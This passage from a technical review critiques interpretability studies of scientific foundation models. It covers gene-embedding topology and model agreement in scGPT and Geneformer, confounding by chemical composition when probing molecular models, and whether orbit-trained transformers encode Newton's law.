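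The most robust result combined clusters of genes in scGPT with TRRUST, an external database of which transcription factors activate or repress which genes, and improved AUROC by 0.094. It beat nulls that shuffled the activation and repression labels, which shows that the labels matter. But those nulls left scGPT's clusters in place, so they don't test whether the clusters matter. A comparison with the TRRUST features alone would show how much the embeddings contribute. Adding more biological databases raised the improvement to as much as 0.134, but progressively fewer results beat their nulls, and eventually none did. The added information evidently predicted regulation for reasons that the nulls could also reproduce.

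### Loops among the genes

Some of the hypotheses concerned loops in the arrangement of genes, which the study relates to feedback in gene networks. Persistent homology detects loops by linking all points within some distance of each other and gradually increasing that distance. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides form a loop at a distance of 1, and the diagonals fill it in at about 1.41. The loop's persistence is the difference, about 0.41. Long persistence suggests a real hole in the data, while random scatter produces many short-lived loops.

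The study used PCA to reduce the vectors of 350 genes to 20 dimensions, applied this method, and summed the persistence of all the loops. The total was significantly higher than for shuffled features in 11 of 12 layers for the first lung dataset and in all 12 layers for the others. Each comparison used only 20 shuffles, so the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The reported p-values, such as 0.006, must therefore rely on an assumed shape for the null distribution.

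The meaning of this result depends on whether the shuffling came before or after PCA. Two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have principal components with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Shuffling the features before PCA removes the correlation, so both component variances become about 1. This changes the covariance spectrum, so real and shuffled data could differ in their loops just because one cloud is more elongated than the other. Shuffling the components after PCA keeps the spectrum, because the components were already uncorrelated, and therefore tests for structure beyond it.

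The paper on the 141 hypotheses does not specify whether the shuffle came before or after PCA. Kendiukhov's study of scGPT's leading directions reports the same loop results and describes the shuffle as permuting values within each of the 512 original dimensions, so it probably came before PCA. In that study, shuffling raised the effective rank, another measure of how many directions the data use, from 1.6 to 28.9 in the last layer. The null therefore probably did not preserve the covariance spectrum, so the test cannot show that the loops are more than a consequence of that spectrum. Shuffling the principal components, or using covariance-matched surrogates like those for brain recordings, would fix this.

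The study compared the real graph of nearest neighbours with graphs rewired so that each gene kept its number of neighbours, and none of 24 tests was significant. This shows that the real graph has no more loop structure than random graphs with the same degrees. The study concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but if they did, the real graph should have had more loop structure than the rewired ones, because rewiring destroys that information.

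Random graphs are also a poor comparison because they have many loops. For example, a graph of 350 genes with 12 links each has 2,100 links in all, and so 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent loops. Random rewiring leaves only about 220 triangles, and each triangle can fill at most one loop, so more than 1,500 loops stay open. In a real nearest-neighbour graph, two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, so there are many more triangles and far fewer open loops. Unless the study measured persistence in a way that avoids this problem, an embedding with a genuine large loop would probably fail the test too.

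The two papers classify the same results differently. The one on 141 hypotheses lists the loops among its robust findings, while the other lists them among signals that did not survive rigorous controls. Neither null can show whether the loops are real. Shao (2026) met a similar problem in *sctopo*, a software package for finding loops in single-cell data, and removed its p-values and several quality scores because they did not separate real loops from technical ones.

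### Do scGPT and Geneformer agree?

The study also compared the two models' vectors for about 320 genes, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of each model's dimensions such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average correlation was 0.80. After this alignment, a gene's nearest match in the other model was the same gene 72% of the time.

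Canonical correlations can be high even for unrelated data, because the method chooses the weights to maximise them. Suppose that the models have p and q dimensions and that the comparison covers n genes. After centring, each dimension is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so the second model's dimensions span a q-dimensional subspace of it. The projection of a random unit vector onto this subspace has an average squared length of q/(n − 1). The average squared canonical correlation, when p is at most q, is therefore

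average r² = q/(n − 1)

With 320 genes and 20 dimensions per model, this is 0.063, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.25. With 100 dimensions per model it is 0.31, or a typical correlation of 0.56. Once q reaches n − 1, all the correlations are exactly 1, whatever the data.

The study typically reduced the vectors to 10 to 20 dimensions first. If it did so here, overfitting explains only a small part of the 0.80. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the 72%, since rotating one model's vectors, which leaves much less freedom to overfit, matched 40% of genes correctly. But the study does not report whether it fitted the alignment to one set of genes and tested it on another. Fitting the alignment to 160 genes and matching the other 160 would give a much more reliable estimate.

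Testing on held-out genes would also help explain why 19 other methods did so much worse, matching fewer than 1% of genes correctly. The study concludes that the models share the overall shape of gene space but not the position of each gene. A 72% success rate on new genes would contradict this, because it would mean that a linear map can locate most genes individually. Part of the gap may arise because canonical correlation analysis is told which vectors belong to the same gene, whereas some of the 19 methods had to infer this from the shape of the two clouds of vectors alone. That task is much harder, and failing at it does not show that the models place genes differently.

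Even if the models' agreement is real, it may not come from shared knowledge of regulation. The study computed both models' vectors from cells of the same tissues, so both could reflect how strongly each gene is expressed there and which genes it varies with. Aligning each model with the raw expression data in the same way would test this. Kendiukhov's other comparison of the two models is a further reason for caution, because a permutation test found no significant alignment (p > 0.3) even though the raw cosine similarity between their gene embeddings was 0.825.

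### Hypotheses chosen by an AI agent

If all 141 hypotheses were false, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about seven positives. The 27 initial positives clearly exceed this, but the system chose its hypotheses as testing went on. After each round, a language model reviewed all the earlier results and proposed two to four new hypotheses, often refinements of ones that had worked. From about the 70th hypothesis on, the system judged nearly every new measure by how much it improved on an earlier success.

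Such adaptive testing makes ordinary corrections for multiple testing too weak. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent, worthless measures on one dataset. The probability that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent then refines the best one, the new version will usually correlate with the old one and look good on the same data by the same accident. Counting it as a single extra test ignores the selection that led to it. Agreement across tissues, random seeds and data splits helps, but much less than it seems if the comparisons share genes and use the same database of regulatory links.

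The usual remedy is to keep some data from the agent until the end, then test the final claims on them once. The study did not use its second lung dataset to tune parameters, but the system reported results on it during the search, so the agent could take them into account. The strict audit was the last of the 141 hypotheses and used the same tissues. The second lung dataset had the worst margin in that audit, which is consistent with the search having overfitted the other data.

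The study of scGPT's leading directions came from a similar automated search, which tested 183 hypotheses without correcting for multiple comparisons. One of its main findings is that the first direction separates secreted proteins from those that stay inside the cell, with p = 0.004 from 500 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.05/183, or 0.00027, but 500 shuffles cannot give a value below 0.002. Kendiukhov also interprets a brief signal for mitochondrial proteins in the early layers as a step along the route by which cells secrete proteins. Mitochondria are not on that route, so the interpretation seems to have been fitted to the result afterwards.

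An automated search has a clear advantage over most research because it can record every failure. Readers can compare the successes here with the roughly 70 of 141 hypotheses that were clearly negative. When researchers try many analyses by hand and publish only the one that worked, readers don't know how many they tried.

### Simple baselines from another group

All three of these studies come from one researcher, so independent evidence is especially important. Souza and Mehta compared simple pipelines with several foundation models (see the discussion of UMAP). In one test, they used labelled testis cells from one mammal to identify cell types in another. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the labels and gives every cell type equal weight. A method with no fitted parameters, which compares each cell with the average expression profile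 of each type, scored 0.679, while the best foundation model, Geneformer, scored 0.639. But on human cell types, a newer model, TranscriptFormer, scored slightly higher than the simple pipeline (0.911 versus 0.887).

Souza and Mehta also tested links between genes and five transcription factors. For each factor, they selected the cells in which it was most active and compared how often another gene appeared in those cells with how often that gene appeared in all cells. If a gene is present in 60% of the selected cells and 30% of all cells, its score is log 2. They computed the equivalent score from TranscriptFormer's predictions and checked the links from both methods against STRING, a database of associations between proteins. Among the top 25 genes for each factor, STRING supported 75% of those from plain co-expression and 62% of those from TranscriptFormer. Among all significant links,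 it supported 63% for both methods.

This agrees with Kendiukhov's finding that a foundation model's gene networks need not improve on simple statistics, and extends it to another model and another way of extracting links. However, STRING is not a database of regulation, and its combined score counts co-expression as evidence, which may favour the simpler method. Five transcription factors in one tissue are also a small sample. Knockdowns of many transcription factors, combined with measurements of where each one binds to DNA, would allow a better comparison of both methods with gene-level features.

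## Molecular geometry and the confound of chemical composition

In the single-cell models, simple statistics of individual genes predicted knockdown responses better than attention did. In chemistry, the comparable baseline is composition, the number of atoms of each element in a molecule. If a probe predicts a molecular property from a model's representations, the model may represent how the atoms are arranged, or the probe may rely only on composition.

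Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, measured this confound on QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules. A linear regression on the fraction of each element and the number of atoms explains about 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals. The same regression explains 87% of the variance in polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field displaces the electrons. A probe's R² of 0.87 for polarizability may therefore reflect composition alone.

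*Obtaining transferable chemical insight from solving machine-learning classification problems* (2022) reports a similar result for thermodynamic properties in QM9. Atom counts alone, such as (2, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the H, C, N, O and F atoms in formaldehyde, did as well as the Coulomb matrix, which also includes the distances between atoms.

### Removing composition by regression

Steier's method, Compositional Probe Decomposition, subtracts the part of each representation that composition predicts. Let X be the n-by-d matrix of representations, and let Z be an n-by-6 matrix with the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine and the standardised number of atoms. Ordinary least squares regression of X on Z gives the coefficients

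B = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

and the residual representations are X − ZB. On the data used for the fit, every column of the residual has zero correlation with every composition feature. Steier then predicts the property from the residual with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

A small example has one composition feature, one activation and four molecules, A to D. A and B are isomers of each other, as are C and D, so the molecules in each pair have the same formula but a different arrangement of atoms.

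| Molecule | Oxygen atoms | Activation | Residual | Gap (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | +1 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 7 | +1 | 6 |

The regression predicts an activation of 2 for A and B and 6 for C and D, which leaves the residuals in the table. A linear probe on the raw activation predicts a smaller gap when the activation is higher, with an R² of 0.5. This negative relation comes entirely from oxygen, which is associated with high activations and small gaps. Within each pair of isomers, the molecule with the higher activation has the larger gap. A probe on the residual therefore predicts a larger gap when the residual is higher, with an R² of 0.1.

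That R² of 0.1 is also the highest possible here, because the number of oxygen atoms explains the other 0.9 of the variance. In general, a linear probe on the residual can explain at most the share of variance that composition leaves unexplained, which is 0.61 for the HOMO–LUMO gap in QM9.

Steier divides the molecules into five parts, fits both the regression and the probe on four of them, and tests on the fifth. Fitting the regression on all the molecules would let the test molecules influence the residuals that the probe learns from. Fitting it within each fold raised the scores by about 0.04 on average and left the ranking of the models unchanged.

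### Ten models and their training objectives

Steier applied the method to ten models and 2,000 molecules, using final-layer representations averaged over atoms. The table gives the R² for the gap before and after removing composition. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | Trained to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Gap | 0.949 | 0.533 |
| ViSNet | Gap | 0.877 | 0.513 |
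| MACE | Gap | 0.715 | 0.439 |
| MACE, large pretrained version | Energy and forces | 0.786 | 0.364 |
| ANI-2x | Energy | 0.771 | 0.331 |
| PaiNN | Energy | 0.656 | 0.310 |
| SchNet | Energy | 0.692 | 0.262 |
| DimeNet++ | Energy | 0.617 | 0.240 |
| MACE, 97 epochs | Energy | 0.289 | 0.101 |
| MACE, 30 epochs | Energy | 0.342 | 0.081 |

Steier concludes that the training objective matters more than the architecture. The main evidence comes from training the same architecture on different targets. PaiNN scored 0.533 when trained on the gap and 0.310 when trained on energy, and MACE fell from 0.439 to about 0.1 or less. Steier's explanation is that a molecule's total energy depends mostly on its composition, so training on energy does less to make structure easy to read from a model's representations.

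The advantage of the gap-trained models is partly expected, because training on the gap shapes a network's last layers to make the gap easy to read out, so a linear probe on them should do well. The energy-trained PaiNN also had a test error of about 30 eV, far larger than the usual energy difference between isomers, so poor training may have kept it from learning much about structure. Yet it beat the gap-trained version on all three of the other properties that Steier tested, such as vibrational energy (0.248 compared with 0.188). This shows that it was not simply a worse network and supports the view that training determines which properties are easy to read.

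The comparison between versions of MACE is weaker. Even before composition was removed, representations from the energy-trained versions predicted the gap less well than the six composition features alone (0.289 and 0.342, compared with 0.389). Steier also appears to have taken these representations from a different output of the network than the one used for the gap-trained version.

### What boosted trees recover from the residuals

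As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from the residuals. Average atomic mass depends only on composition, so a probe should fail if the residuals contain no information about composition. Ridge regression failed, with an R² of about −0.003, but gradient-boosted trees reached 0.68 to 0.95. Goodfire's study of Evo 2 used a model of this type, XGBoost. If Steier had used trees to measure geometric information, much of the result could have come from composition.

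The regression removes only linear relations. Suppose molecules have 0, 1, 2 or 3 oxygen atoms, equally often, and an activation equals the cube of this number. The activations are 0, 1, 8 and 27, and the regression line predicts −4.2, 4.6, 13.4 and 22.2. The residuals are therefore 4.2, −3.6, −5.4 and 4.8. They have zero correlation with the number of oxygen atoms, so a linear probe cannot recover it. But the four residuals are all different, so a decision tree with three thresholds recovers the number perfectly.

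The ridge result is not evidence that the representation has lost all information about composition. Average atomic mass is the sum of each element's fraction times its atomic mass, so it is a linear function of the features that Steier removed. A linear probe had to score about zero, no matter how much information about composition remained in other forms.

A linear probe does not avoid the problem either when the property depends nonlinearly on composition. If the gap in this example were the square of the number of oxygen atoms, a linear probe on the residuals would have an R² of 0.08, even though structure plays no part. Some of the scores in the table could be partly due to this effect. Predicting the gap from composition alone with boosted trees would show how large the effect might be. For example, if the trees reached 0.45 instead of 0.39, up to 0.06 of a model's score could come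 from composition.

Regressing a confound out of features can also add information about it to features that had almost none. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this happens when features take only a few values or have skewed distributions. Suppose a feature equals 1 in 50% of the molecules with nitrogen and 51% of those without, and 0 in the rest. Regressing on the presence of nitrogen subtracts each group's average. The possible values become −0.50 and 0.50 for molecules with nitrogen and −0.51 and 0.49 for those without, so a decision tree can now separate the groups exactly.

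Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the features in a dataset of bank customers to destroy their relation to the outcome, then removed the outcome itself as if it were a confound. A decision tree's AUROC for predicting the outcome rose from 0.48 to 0.99. When they removed age, sex, education and depression scores from speech features, the AUROC for diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder rose from 0.71 to 0.86, and their shuffle test suggested that the increase came largely from leaked information about depression. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a smaller unexpected improvement to the same effect.

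Activations are continuous, so the nitrogen example probably doesn't apply to them directly. But they can be skewed, and the leak grows with the number of features, which ranges from 128 to 1,008 in Steier's models. One could test for the leak by shuffling each column of the representations across molecules before the regression. If the trees still recovered average atomic mass, the information would have come from the regression. Steier does not report this test, so both mechanisms may have contributed to the trees' scores.

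Steier also fitted small neural networks to the residuals and interpreted their high scores as evidence that the residuals contain geometric information in a nonlinear form. For ANI-2x, the R² for the gap rose from 0.331 to 0.784. As explained above, predictions that are uncorrelated with composition can't have an R² above 0.611, so scores such as 0.784, or the 0.833 that the same kind of network reached for PaiNN, must come partly from composition.

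### Comparing molecules with the same formula

Isomers have the same composition, so composition cannot help predict which of two isomers has the larger gap. Among the 2,000 molecules, Steier found 38,784 pairs of isomers. For each pair, a logistic regression used the difference between the two residual vectors to predict which molecule had the larger gap. It was right for 94.6% of pairs with PaiNN and 66.5% with the energy-trained MACE. When given only the part of the representation that composition predicts, it was right for 52.5%. That part is the same for both isomers, so the classifier was probably just giving the more common answer.

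Steier presents this as a validation of the removal step, but that step cancels out. If molecules i and j have the same composition z, then

(xᵢ − zB) − (xⱼ − zB) = xᵢ − xⱼ

so the raw representations would give the same result. The test is good evidence that they distinguish isomers, but it cannot show whether the regression removed composition or preserved geometry.

The accuracies may also be too high. Each of the 1,931 molecules appears in about 40 pairs, so if Steier split the pairs at random, most of the test molecules also appeared in training pairs. Wide representations make it easier for the classifier to memorise molecules. ANI-2x, the widest at 1,008 numbers per molecule, ranks above the pretrained MACE here but below it in the regression results. Keeping all pairs that involve a test molecule out of training would remove this problem.

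Matching by design has a clear advantage over statistical removal. Composition does not vary within a group of isomers, so no function of composition, linear or not, can help a probe, and there is no regression that could leak information. However, matching excludes molecules without isomers in the sample and gives no information about differences between formulas. QM9 suits this approach well because, according to *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space* (2015), it includes 6,095 isomers of C₇H₁₀O₂, enough to train and test a probe on a single composition.

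Isomers usually differ in their bonds as well as in their three-dimensional shape, and Steier acknowledges that "geometric information" here includes both. *Selected Machine Learning of HOMO-LUMO gaps with Improved Data-Efficiency* (2021) reports that the number of unsaturated (double or triple) bonds predicts the gap well in a related dataset. A model could therefore order many pairs of isomers correctly by counting these bonds. A stricter test would use diastereomers, which have the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. Researchers have generated 9,868 additional diastereomers of C₇H₁₀O₂ for another purpose.

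### Concept erasure

Steier's regression is a form of concept erasure, which aims to remove one kind of information from a representation and keep the rest. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every feature has zero covariance with the concept. Their method, also called LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible change to the representation:

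1. Rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance.
2. Remove the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Once fitted, LEACE can be applied to inputs whose concept label is unknown. Belrose and colleagues used it to test whether language models rely on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. Erasing composition from every layer of a molecular model would similarly test how much its predictions rely on composition.

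For the gap, LEACE and regression ranked Steier's models in the same order, and their R² values differed by 0.012 on average. This agreement is weak confirmation because both methods enforce zero covariance between the representation and composition. Belrose and colleagues show that when the concept is known for every input, as composition is, the regression residual is the closest representation to the original that meets this condition. Neither method prevents a nonlinear probe from recovering composition.

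Protection against nonlinear probes is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is generally intractable without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that hides a concept better when it keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger protection can also remove other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that complete erasure can preserve everything else under ideal conditions, but they assume the concept is independent of the rest of the content. Composition and structure are not independent, because a formula limits which structures are possible.

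### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a flexible probe's success comes from the probe itself. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The measure, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

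| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, and it memorises random tags far better, so its lead is weak evidence about ELMo. The network with ten hidden units shows that a nonlinear probe can be fairly selective if it is small enough.

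*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, using two controls that would translate well to molecules. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For molecules, the first control could give all isomers of a formula the same random gap, which would test how well a probe can memorise formulas. The second could shuffle the real gaps among isomers, which controls for composition in the same way as the restricted shuffle for similarity scores.

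High selectivity on the random-gap control would not rule out the confound. A linear probe given only the six composition features predicts real gaps with an R² of 0.39, but it would do badly on random gaps because they have no linear relation to composition. It would therefore appear selective without having any information about structure.

Low selectivity can be misleading too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked like the least selective because it reached 74% on a control task, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. If a representation already identifies each word clearly, high control accuracy isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control task has the probe memorise one fixed tag per word, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb.

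### What linear removal and linear probes miss

Removing composition can remove real structural information. For ordinary organic molecules made of QM9's five elements,

rings + extra bonds = (2C + 2 + N − H − F) / 2

where the letters stand for the number of atoms of each element, a double bond counts as one extra bond and a triple bond as two. Benzene, C₆H₆, has (12 + 2 − 6)/2 = 4, from one ring and three double bonds. C₇H₁₀O₂ always has three, but its isomers divide them differently between rings and extra bonds. If a model computes this total from the actual bonds, regression on atom counts removes it completely, because it is a linear function of those counts. Steier's element fractions and atom number would remove most of it. The formula may also explain why composition predicts the gap as well as it does, since the amount of hydrogen carries information about double bonds.

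He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear erasure involves a trade-off whenever the concept and the property are associated. Suppose that 80% of molecules with oxygen have a small gap, compared with 30% of those without. Let s and l be the average vectors, after erasure, of molecules with small and large gaps. If oxygen made no difference to these averages within either gap group, then equal averages with and without oxygen, which erasure guarantees, would require

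0.8s + 0.2l = 0.3s + 0.7l

and therefore s = l, so no linear probe could predict the gap. If the gap is still linearly readable, oxygen must still affect the averages among molecules with similar gaps. He and colleagues found this in chest X-rays, where an attacker could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE had removed it from the data as a whole. Their proof covers two-valued labels, but Steier's residuals very probably involve a similar trade-off.

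One can avoid altering the representation by comparing its score with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is the R² that simple inputs achieve, and a ceiling, which is the R² that the full input could achieve. The normalised score is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaled between a floor of 0.389 and a ceiling of 1, SchNet's raw R² of 0.692 for the gap becomes 0.50. A raw R² of 0.90 for polarizability would become only 0.24, because composition already explains 0.868 of the variance. Garg estimates the floor with both linear and nonlinear predictors, so the floor would also include nonlinear effects of composition on the gap.

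Linear probes can also miss information that a model represents. On the residuals, replacing the linear probe with a neural network raised R² for the gap from 0.100 to 0.439 for the energy-trained MACE and from 0.260 to 0.470 for SchNet. Both new scores are below 0.611, so the increase could come from geometry, leftover composition or both. Steier's ranking therefore shows how easily a linear probe can read structure from each model, not how much structure the model represents. Fitting the same neural network to some of the C₇H₁₀O₂ isomers and testing it on the others would measure the nonlinear information without the composition confound.

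## Do models of moving bodies encode the physical law?

Chemists have no short formula for the HOMO-LUMO gap, so it is hard to tell how much a chemistry model knows about it. Planetary orbits are simpler, because Newton's law gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had found that planets move along ellipses. That is enough to predict where a planet will be, but it does not give the force on it. A network trained on orbits could likewise predict paths by continuing curves, without computing any forces.

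Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a 109-million-parameter transformer. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, whose positions it received at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU (1 AU is Earth's average distance from the Sun), so that the transformer could predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. On unseen orbits, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

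Even perfect predictions of an orbit can fit more than one law, as Yuan and Liu (2026) show in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* Suppose a planet circles at distance 1 with speed 1. An inverse-square force and a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance, both of strength 1 at that distance, produce exactly the same motion. If the planet instead starts from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square force and 2 under the spring-like force. The training data of Vafa and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they contain orbits of many sizes, and all orbits around a star would take the same time under a spring-like force. The transformer could therefore have learned the right law from these data.

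### The inductive-bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data leave the answer open. If a model has learned Newtonian mechanics, then after a few examples of a new quantity it should generalise according to the mechanical state, meaning the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested this as follows:

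1. Describe each point of an orbit by its state, a list of six numbers.
2. Choose a random weighted sum of these numbers as the quantity to predict. (They drew 50 sums and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states.)
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on 100 examples of this quantity.
4. Repeat with new datasets to get 100 fine-tuned copies, and apply them all to the same unseen inputs.
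5. For many pairs of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are on average.
6. Compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state.

The transformer's copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. If the transformer generalised by state, its copies would give similar predictions for the pairs that the oracle treats as similar.

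Testing an untrained transformer the same way would show how much of this failure comes from the procedure. Vafa and colleagues report that comparison for the board game Othello, though not for orbits, and it casts doubt on the probe. A transformer pre-trained on game transcripts scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843. But when both learned to predict which player had more pieces, the pre-trained transformer was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%. Pre-training had evidently taught the transformer much about the board that the probe did not detect, possibly because the Othello version gives each board a random label, so knowing how boards resemble each other doesn't help. The orbit version uses smooth functions of the state and may be less affected.

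### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces directly. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, here using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each:

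| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

For comparison, an oracle predicted each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar true states. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples.

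Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits well, the best one can easily change from sample to sample. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it was at most 0.001, so the second formula gives 0.540 for every planet and barely describes a law. The table is therefore good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they follow five other laws.

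The test of force strength is also difficult because a small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the path alone doesn't determine the force. Vafa and colleagues added two labelled forces from each test orbit to the training data, which fixes the scale, but the network then had to memorise a scale for each of 1,000 orbits. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre, and the sizes of their orbits give the ratio of their masses. The network still failed, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁e⁻ʳ, so hidden masses can't fully explain the failure.

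### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the transformer had learned about forces and that fine-tuning overwrote this knowledge. Fine-tuning changes all the weights to suit a small new dataset, so a failure afterwards may say little about the original network. Their alternative, PhyIP, leaves the network unchanged:

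1. Freeze the pre-trained network and record its activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear readout that predicts a physical quantity at the next time step, with the same weights at all times.
3. Test the readout on systems whose parameters lie outside the range used in pre-training.
4. Apply symbolic regression to the readout's predictions, and test the resulting formula on the same systems.

They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of predicting the force on 50 test sets.

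| Method | Average percentage error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, frozen activations | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| Linear readout, raw inputs | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Separate linear readout for each time step | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Small neural network, frozen activations | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5 | 0.05 |

These results show that fine-tuning can fail badly even when a simple readout of the original network does well. The failure Vafa and colleagues found therefore can't establish that their transformer had no information about forces.

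Internò and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network. In the deeper layers, the CKA between activations before and after fine-tuning fell below 0.2. In the units whose weights changed most, correlations with speed and distance dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of 1, and they suggest that such narrow data made the network more likely to discard information it no longer needed.

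However, a fall of 0.15 is small compared with the fall from 0.91 to 0.05 in the force predictions. The paper also doesn't specify whether the linear readout was trained on the same narrow data as the fine-tuned network. If it was trained on more varied systems, that alone could explain part of its advantage. The listed learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.001, is also five times the rate that worked best when Vafa and colleagues predicted force vectors, and a higher rate usually changes a network more. Fitting a new linear readout to the fine-tuned activations would show whether the information about force was lost or just no longer reached the output.

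The symbolic regression is weaker evidence than the correlations. Internò and colleagues report that it recovered the inverse-square law, but the formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and the inverse-square part includes neither mass. At r = 10, that part is 0.001, so the sine term would dominate unless it was also very small. They selected this formula from seven candidates. Another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that increases with distance.

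### When the readout does the physics

The opposite error is to credit a network with a computation that the readout performs. Suppose a network stores only the position x and velocity v of a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness. The energy is

E = ½x² + ½v²

A probe that can square its inputs predicts the energy perfectly, even though the network never computed it. Decoding energy therefore doesn't show that the network represents energy itself.

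A linear probe for energy on x and v would fail here if positive and negative values were equally common, since x and −x give the same energy. But it could succeed on the outputs of a layer with random weights. For example, if one unit passes on only positive values of x and another passes on only positive values of −x, their outputs add up to |x|. Many such units with random weights and thresholds can approximate x² and v² closely, so a linear probe can decode energy from an untrained layer.

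Two baselines address these possibilities. Fitting the same probe to the raw inputs shows whether the probe can compute the quantity itself. Fitting it to the activations of an untrained copy of the network shows whether random nonlinear features are enough. (Control tasks, discussed for molecules, mainly test whether a probe can memorise labels.)

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) shows that a quantity computed from an untrained network's activations can correlate strongly with energy. Bao trained DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict what happens next, on videos of a swinging pendulum, then searched for polynomials of the activations that stayed constant during each swing. In three trained networks, the resulting quantity had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with energy. In six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to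 0.91, so even a correlation of 0.9 is not good evidence of learning. The search did not find energy in every case, since the correlations were below 0.1 in networks trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy.

Bao also tested whether the quantity matters for prediction. The quantity drifted as the trained networks predicted 50 steps ahead, and adjusting the activations to bring it back towards its initial value reduced the error by 2.9% to 3.5%. Doing the same with random polynomials usually increased the error, although for one of the three networks, 3 of 20 worked better than the recovered quantity. This is modest evidence that the networks' predictions depend on something like energy, which decoding alone could not have provided.

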